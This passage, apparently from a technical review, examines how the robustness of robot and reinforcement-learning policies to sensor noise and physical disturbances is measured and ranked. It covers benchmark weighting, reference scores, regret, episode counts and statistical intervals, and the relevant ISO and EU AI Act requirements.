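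ATLA-SA-PPO's lead is weaker evidence for adversarial training than it looks, because the extra training steps or the memory could explain it. The adversarial test is described as requiring a policy without memory, and the paper does not explain how the team applied it to ATLA-SA-PPO, which has memory. If the attack was weaker against this policy, its score would be too high.

The ranking also covers only one robot and two types of perturbation. None of the five settings is a constant offset or a missing reading, although the library can produce offsets. The library groups late observations with late actions as "latency". Counting late observations as observation disturbances would raise the number of settings from five to eight and might change the leader.

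### Several disturbances at once

Real robots rarely have only one fault, so Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest online and offline robust algorithms, under several disturbances at once. On both Hopper and Pusher, the combination lowered scores more than any of the disturbances did alone, and both algorithms fell below half of their clean scores.

Changing the physics did the most harm on both tasks. On Hopper, delaying the actions by one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) was the next most harmful and lowered the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over. On Pusher, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter.

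These rankings depend on the ranges the team chose. The Pusher ranges follow an earlier study and are extremely wide, with parts of the arm weighing between 0.03 and 32 times their normal weight. The sensor noise in the same test is only an eighth of each reading's usual spread. The Hopper combination has no sensor noise, so only the Pusher result is relevant to how noisy observations combine with other faults.

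### Blur and brightness

Chen and colleagues trained a copy of π0.5 to fit batteries, using demonstrations with two robot arms, then applied eight disturbances in simulation. The policy received images from three cameras and the angles of the arms' joints. It coped with a large change in brightness but not with a much smaller amount of blur.

Blur can do more harm than brightening while changing the image less. For example, suppose a row of four pixels crosses the edge of an object, and we either brighten each pixel by half or blur the row by averaging each pixel with its neighbours.

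| Image | Pixel values | Average change | Step at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 | – | 0.20 |
| Brighter | 0.60, 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Blurred | 0.40, 0.47, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Brightening changes the pixels about seven times as much as blurring does, but it makes the edge clearer, while blurring removes two thirds of the step at the edge. A policy that has to locate a small battery needs the edges more than the overall brightness.

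This test scored performance by how closely the arms' joints followed a recorded demonstration, not by how often the battery went in, so a policy that succeeded with a different movement would lose points. The result also comes from a single trained model, so it is better evidence of a mismatch between how much an image changes and how much performance drops than of how often π0.5 would fail with a blurred camera.

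### Naming the disturbed component

Wibowo and colleagues argue in their 2026 taxonomy that calling a method "robust" means little without naming the disturbance, since a method can do well under one disturbance and badly under another. In their taxonomy, the observations, the physics and the reward can change, and so can the starting state, such as the layout of a room, and the way the policy runs, for example with its numbers stored less precisely. They also consider when the change happens, which can be between training and testing, while the policy is still learning, or both.

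Robust-Gymnasium reports that PPO, trained without noise, had a return of 5,751 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The table shows its return when Gaussian noise was present only during the test.

| Noise added to | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | 3,790 | 3,072 |

At a noise scale of 0.10, PPO lost 84% of its return under observation noise and 34% under action noise. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the table shows that this policy's performance under action noise is a poor guide to its performance with noisy sensors.

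In their own experiment, the ranking of three algorithms reversed completely. The algorithms learned to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid, and after 250 episodes one component changed while learning continued. In one version, the agent's view of nearby cells shifted by one cell in each direction. In another, the obstacles began to move. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

| Algorithm | Before the change | After the view shifted | After the obstacles moved |
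|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 44% | 80% |
| A2C | 81% | 56% | 59% |
| PPO | 73% | 76% | 46% |

PPO was best with the shifted view and worst with moving obstacles, while DQN was the opposite. These figures include recovery through further learning, so they don't measure how a frozen policy would perform. PPO was still improving before the change, which may have helped it.

Sorting by component can also make a broad conclusion more precise. Chen and colleagues conclude that "semantic" disturbances, which include blur, changed colours and moved goals, affect π0.5 more than physical ones. In Wibowo and colleagues' scheme, blur changes the observation, but a different starting position for the goal changes the state. A better camera might fix the blur but would not help a policy that had memorised the goal's original position.

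### How the choice of tests sets the ranking

Averaging over many disturbances means giving each one a weight. Wibowo and colleagues collected results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 visual test suite, that show how much the choice of weights matters. The table gives the success rates of two methods on robot-hand tasks at the harder of two levels.

| Method | Changed colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera | Average of all three |
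|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 60% | 56% | 16% | 44% |
| SGQN | 32% | 32% | 51% | 38% |

PIE-G wins if all three tests count equally. But changed colours and a moving background both alter the scene's appearance, so a tester could reasonably treat them as one category and the camera's position as another. The same results then put SGQN ahead, 41.5% to 37%.

The same thing can happen less visibly in a long list of tests. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found that the average score on ImageNet-C reflects a network's robustness to blur more than its robustness to brightness changes. That average could mislead an engineer choosing a network for a robot that works in changing light.

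RobustRLlib reduces one source of imbalance by averaging scores across the disturbances within each factor, then across the factors within each task, and giving every task equal weight. The three walking and running tasks have 72 of the 110 online disturbances, so they would make up 65% of the final score if every disturbance counted equally, but they make up only half. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on these tasks, while those that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in the online maze and in car racing. More weight on walking and running would therefore favour SAC.

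A single task can dominate the average even when all tasks have equal weight. A method that gained 60 points on one of six tasks and nothing on the others would gain 10 points on average, about the size of the robust algorithms' lead at Q1.

The ranking also depends on whether the score measures total errors or only the drop in performance caused by the disturbance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) already reported both scores for image classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that the two still rank models differently when the models answer questions about images. Models from the Qwen family, which are accurate on clean images, tended to do well on total errors. The InternVL3.5 models did better when the score measured how much of the benefit of seeing the image was lost.

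Some failures do not appear in a performance average. Chen and colleagues tested two methods on opening a drawer with a robot arm under changed physics, and both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. One kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, and the other never did.

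## What a policy's score under noise should be compared with

A ranking also depends on the reference, the number testers compare each score with. A success rate of 60% under noise looks poor if the same policy reaches 95% with clean observations, but excellent if no policy could exceed 65% with the same noisy readings. The table lists six references and where testers have used them.

| Reference | Where testers used it | Useful for finding out | How it can mislead |
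|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own clean score | Corrupted camera images, robot arms, driving planners | How much the noise costs this policy | A weak policy, or one that ignores its sensors, has little to lose |
| A rival method | Indoor navigators, driving planners, the 20 algorithms in RobustRLlib | Which of the tested methods to use | The rival may have different sensors or be badly tuned for noise |
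| A near-optimal solution with the same information | Odour search and, roughly, Go, where a stronger program judged the moves | How much of the loss a better policy could avoid | The solver needs an exact noise model, and a judge can be wrong |
| A worst-case limit | Simulated walking robots, Atari games | How low the score could fall for errors of a given size | The search may miss the worst case, which may also almost never occur |
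| A human's or regulator's requirement | Recorded human driving, Tesla's camera warnings | Whether the policy is good enough to use | The requirement may concern something else, such as warning the driver in time |
| A policy without the sensor | Joining two parts in one hand | Whether the noisy sensor still helps | A badly trained baseline makes the sensor look useful |

### A worked example

Suppose policy A succeeds in 95% of episodes with clean observations and 60% under noise, while policy B succeeds in 70% and 58%. A policy trained without the noisy sensor (the no-sensor baseline) succeeds in 40%. The best possible policy with the same noisy readings would succeed in 65%. The noisy sensor can therefore add at most 25 points, and the share of this gain that a policy captures is

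$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{score under noise} - \text{no-sensor score}}{\text{best achievable score} - \text{no-sensor score}}.$$

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 95% | 70% |
| Score under noise | 60% | 58% |
| Retention | 63% | 83% |
| Share of gain | 20/25 = 80% | 18/25 = 72% |

B looks much more robust than A if we compare retention. Its retention is high mainly because its clean score is low. A scores higher both with clean observations and under this noise, so it is a better choice than B for anyone who expects these conditions.

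Retention can reverse a ranking because it divides each policy's score by a different number. The share of gain uses the same two reference numbers for every policy, so it always ranks policies in the same order as their raw scores. It also shows how much room for improvement is left. A is only 5 points below the best achievable score, so a better policy could add at most 5 points, and an engineer who wants much more than 60% needs a better sensor.

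B's retention could still matter if the noise might get worse. If both scores kept falling in a straight line, B would overtake A once the noise was about 9% more severe than in the test. Real scores often don't fall in a straight line, so the tester should measure them at higher severities rather than guess them from retention.

The share of gain is very sensitive to the baseline. If a policy without the sensor could reach 59%, A would capture only about 17% of the available gain and B would score lower than the policy without the sensor, though neither A's nor B's retention would change.

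For most robots, nobody can calculate the best achievable score. A tester can use the best score that any known policy has reached with the same noisy readings, but a better policy may exist, so the resulting shares can be too high. If the tester instead uses the score of a policy that receives the true state, the shares can be too low, because it may be that no policy can reach that score from noisy readings.

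### Whether the sensor still helps

The assembly study by Pei and colleagues shows why the no-sensor baseline matters. A large constant offset made their main policy worse at the syringe task than a baseline that had no camera and received only the hand's joint angles.

Retention alone could not have shown this. A policy that keeps half of its clean score under noise may seem robust, even when a simpler policy that doesn't use the sensor would score higher.

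On another task, fitting the cap on a marker pen, the camera still helped at the largest errors reported. The table compares the rewards, and its last column shows the share of the camera's benefit that the policy kept, where 0% is the baseline's reward and 100% is the reward under ordinary training conditions.

| Condition | Reward | Share of ordinary reward | Share of camera's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
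| Ordinary training conditions | 1,280 | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise, 3 cm | 964 | 75% | 66% |
| Constant offset, 3 cm | 671 | 52% | 35% |
| No object positions | 338 | 26% | 0% |

The ordinary conditions already include random position errors of 1 cm, so the score of 1,280 was measured with some noise. With the offset, the policy kept about half of its reward but only about a third of the benefit of having a camera.

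The baseline can also help explain why a policy seems robust. Pei and colleagues suspect that their policy coped with random noise partly by relying on its memory of the joint angles. If so, its high score is partly due to the task needing little vision, rather than to the policy handling noisy positions well.

A fair no-sensor baseline has to be trained on the task without the sensor, with as much training as the main policy. Blanking the camera of a policy that trained with one would probably give too low a score, because that policy was never trained to do the task without it. The noisy camera would then look more useful than it is.

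When errors exceed the size at which the two policies perform equally well, the no-sensor policy performs better. If an engineer can detect errors that large, for example by checking the camera against a fixed marker, the robot can switch to the no-sensor policy.

### Regret against the best policy for each condition

Different policies often do best under different kinds of noise. Regret measures how much a tester loses by not using the best available policy in each condition. If $L(\pi, c)$ is the loss of policy $\pi$ in condition $c$, and lower is better, then

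$$\text{regret}(\pi, c) = L(\pi, c) - \min_{\pi'} L(\pi', c).$$

The minimum covers all the policies in the comparison. (Belaire and colleagues' regret-based training uses a different definition.)

Khial, Mhaisen and colleagues (2026), in *SEArch*, apply the idea to a drone that searches for people by radar and can switch between four detectors. The loss ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects missed people and false alarms. The researchers chose the average losses in the first four columns for a simulation rather than measuring them with a real radar.

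| Detector | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Best in each scene | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 |

Choosing the right detector for each scene would cut the loss by more than half. A benchmark that reported only averages would not show this, because the four detectors have almost the same average loss.

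Suppose a mission spends ten steps in each scene and the drone always uses detector 1. The drone's total loss is 11.5. No other single detector would have done better, so its regret against the best fixed choice is zero. Switching to the best detector in every scene would have given a total loss of 5.2, so its regret against the best choice per scene is 6.3. A paper that reports regret therefore has to state which comparison it uses.

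A drone usually can't achieve zero regret per scene, because it isn't told when the scene has changed. Khial and colleagues tested a selector that estimates the best detector from recent losses and restarts every 30 steps. Over 150 steps, its total regret was 5.6 when each scene lasted 50 steps and 15.0 when each lasted 15. The selector is also given the loss of all four detectors after every step, so a real drone would need some way of finding out which of its detections were right.

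Regret removes the effect of a condition's difficulty. Heavy fog raises every policy's loss, but a policy has regret only if another policy has a lower loss in the same fog. However, a policy can have zero regret and still be useless if all the policies it is compared with are useless too.

Chance also inflates measured regret when each policy is tested on few episodes. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 100 episodes. The highest score will average about 67.5%, so a typical policy will seem to have a regret of about 7.5 points when its true regret is zero. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best policy on one set of episodes and measuring regret on another.

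### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison of two methods is informative about them only if little else differs. The policies should have the same sensors and the same access to past observations. Some of OpenVLA-OFT's lead over OpenVLA, for example, came from its wrist camera. Comparing complete systems with different sensors is also reasonable, but the result doesn't show which learning method is better.

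The policies being compared should also be trained with the same noise. A policy trained on blurred images will usually beat one that was not when both are tested on such images, whatever their designs. The simplest solution is to train each policy twice, once with the noise and once without, and report all four scores.

The rival method should also be tuned with as much effort as the policy being tested. The classical indoor navigator that failed with noisy depth, for example, used rules suited to clean depth. *SearchDiffusion* (Karaf, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison in a simulated test of object search, though without added sensor noise. It tested a rival planner, MapEx, both as released and after further training on the kind of floor plans used in the test. The extra training raised MapEx's success rate from 83.3% to 85.6%. A much simpler rule, which sends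 the robot to the nearest unexplored area, also scored 85.6%, and the paper's own planner scored 95.6%.

SearchDiffusion took 307 milliseconds to compute each plan on a workstation, MapEx took 45, and the simple rule took less than 1. The test limited each search to 200 plans rather than to a number of seconds, so it did not penalize slow planning. This hardly matters on a workstation, where SearchDiffusion computes 200 plans in about a minute. On the small computer a robot can carry, it took 3.6 to 3.8 seconds per plan, or about 12 minutes for 200. A tester who cares about speed should set the limit in seconds and use the computer that the robot will have.

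Time limits and stopping rules can also hide the effect of noise. In the box-pushing study by Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues, constant offsets in the policy's readings, with standard deviations of 0.45 cm and 0.09 radians (about 5 degrees), lowered success from 99.1% to 84.5%. The box had to come to rest within 0.75 cm and 0.17 radians of the target. A policy that placed the box exactly on target according to its shifted readings would meet both conditions in only about 71% of episodes, less than the 84.5% observed.

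The explanation is probably that the simulator used the box's true position to decide when to end the episode. The policy could keep nudging the box until it happened to stop in the right place, and it had more time to do this because the researchers had raised the time limit from 10 to 30 seconds. The average time to reach the target rose from 4.9 to 9.1 seconds, which fits this explanation. A robot that must decide for itself when it has finished would not get this help.

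### Choosing the severity and the type of noise

A comparison should cover the errors the real sensor makes. Pei and colleagues measured their camera tracking errors by hiding parts of stationary objects from the camera. Most of the valid position estimates were within 1.5 cm of the estimate for the unhidden object, so a 3 cm error is a severe test. But when very little of the object was visible, the tracking software sometimes made large errors or lost the object, and neither random noise nor a constant offset reproduces that loss.

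The severity of the noise matters even when a tester summarizes the whole curve of success against noise level. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that move a simulated human body with 416 muscles. Its robustness score is the area under that curve, divided by the range of noise levels. For observation noise, it uses five levels from 0 to 0.10. Two hypothetical policies show what this score can miss.

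| Noise level | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| Policy D | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60 |

The area score is the same for both policies, but D is far better if the real sensor's noise is about 0.02, and C succeeds twice as often if it is about 0.10. An engineer who knows how often each noise level occurs can weight the success rates by those frequencies to get the expected success rate in use.

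The test should also include types of noise that none of the policies were trained on. Pei and colleagues trained with random errors in the object positions but not with constant offsets, so their offset test meets this condition. On the marker task, a 3 cm offset reduced the reward about twice as much as random noise of the same size.

A new type of noise can hurt a policy because it is unfamiliar or because it is inherently harder to handle. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues trained with both offsets and random noise, yet in their test the success rate was 84.5% with an offset and 99.0% with equally large random noise. Some of the harm therefore comes from the offset itself, which a policy can't average away. A tester can estimate how much of the damage is due to unfamiliarity by training another copy of the policy with the new type of noise and measuring how much of the damage disappears.

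### How many episodes a comparison needs

If a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 independent episodes, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true success rate.

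Policies A and B score 60% and 58% under noise, on 100 separate episodes each. The 95% interval for the difference is 2 points plus or minus 14, which is too wide to show which policy is better. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points would take about 4,600 episodes per policy.

Dividing by a small available gain magnifies the uncertainty in a policy's success rate. A's share of the available gain was 20/25, or 80%. An error of 10 points in its success rate changes this share by 40 points, even if the tester knows the no-sensor baseline and the best achievable score exactly.

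The simple formula also fails for small samples. Karaf and colleagues' robot succeeded in 8 of 10 real searches. The formula gives an interval from 55% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for samples this small, runs from 49% to 94%.

#### Pairing the episodes

A comparison is more precise when the episodes are paired, so that both policies face the same starting positions and noise. Suppose 100 paired episodes turn out as follows.

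| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 54 | 6 |
| A fails | 4 | 36 |

The scores are again 60% and 58%. Only the 10 episodes with different outcomes affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(6+4) - (6-4)^2/100}}{100} = 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points instead of 7. Getting the same precision without pairing would take nearly five times as many episodes. The interval still runs from about −4 to 8 points, so even this test doesn't show that A is better.

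Pairing helps less if the policies' paths soon separate, because the same random numbers then disturb different situations. The shared map and starting position usually still make the outcomes more alike.

#### Resampling whole maps

Episodes in the same building are not independent. If one building has a confusing corridor, a policy may fail there many times for the same reason. Karaf and colleagues ran 90 searches on 24 maps and allowed for this with a method called the cluster bootstrap:

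1. Draw 24 maps at random from the 24 available, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the searches on each map drawn, and calculate every method's score.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The procedure also keeps the comparisons paired, because it computes every method's score from the same drawn maps. For the retrained version of MapEx, the interval runs from 75% to 94%. Treating the 90 searches as independent would give 78% to 93%, which is too narrow.

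A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If each map has $m$ episodes and the outcomes on one map have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The two MapEx intervals imply a correlation of about 0.26. With that correlation, 100 episodes on five maps ($m = 20$) would give about as much information as 17 independent episodes. Adding maps is therefore usually more informative than adding episodes on the same maps.

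The size of SearchDiffusion's lead also depended on the maps. Of the 90 searches, 51 used maps that the researchers had also used to check MapEx during its retraining. In the other 39, SearchDiffusion found the target 38 times, the simple rule 37 times and the retrained MapEx 36 times. With so few searches on only nine maps, these results don't show which planner is best.

#### Repeating the training

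Running more episodes does not reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs. Suppose five training runs give success rates of 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75% under noise. Their average is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, even if each figure comes from thousands of episodes. Claims about a training method therefore need several runs, unless the claim is only about a particular robot's software, in which case it is enough to test the network that the robot will use.

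Testing many types of noise also produces false positives. If two policies are equally good and a tester compares them under 20 types of noise, on average one comparison will seem significant at the 95% confidence level by chance. The tester should decide in advance which comparison matters most, or require stronger evidence from each.

### What standards and law require

The reference can also be a standard or a legal requirement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of test methods (ISO, 2021), and Part 2 covers mathematical proofs of robustness (ISO, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical tests and was a draft standard in February 2026, according to a listing by the German standards body DIN (*ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, 2026).

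One of the main methods in the draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) uses the drop from normal performance. A system counts as robust if its drop is smaller than a threshold the tester set beforehand. With a threshold of 20 points, policy B would pass with a drop of 12 and policy A would fail with a drop of 35, although A does better under noise.

An organisation can limit this problem by also setting a minimum score under noise. If the minimum were 59%, B would fail too, and the organisation would have to improve one of the policies or relax a requirement. The draft lets the organisation choose the thresholds but requires it to justify them in writing.

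Several of the draft's other rules match good practice in robot tests. Testers must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. For some tests, the draft recommends pairs of inputs that differ only in the perturbation. Under the draft, a system can also be robust if it detects a problem and hands control to a person, which is close to the standard US regulators apply to Tesla.

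The draft is less helpful for closed-loop tests. It notes that a network's outputs can affect its later inputs, but warns that a statistical test may miss some sequences that lead to a dangerous state. It recommends such tests only when the network has few outputs and the tester can run enough sequences.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in the environment they operate in. The article does not set a noise level, a minimum score or a maximum drop in score.

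Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed the timetable and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 15 is in the second. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

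European standards for the Act are still in preparation. Once the EU lists them in its Official Journal, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. An ISO standard creates this presumption only if Europe adopts it and lists it in the same way.

The 2026 regulation also changed which law applies to robots. It moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where the requirements apply through each industry's own laws, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Cars and drones were already in that section. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a further EU act will add the technical requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards, once they exist, until machinery has its own. The general safety requirements for machines apply in the meantime, but a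 company testing a warehouse robot still has to choose its own noise levels and pass mark.
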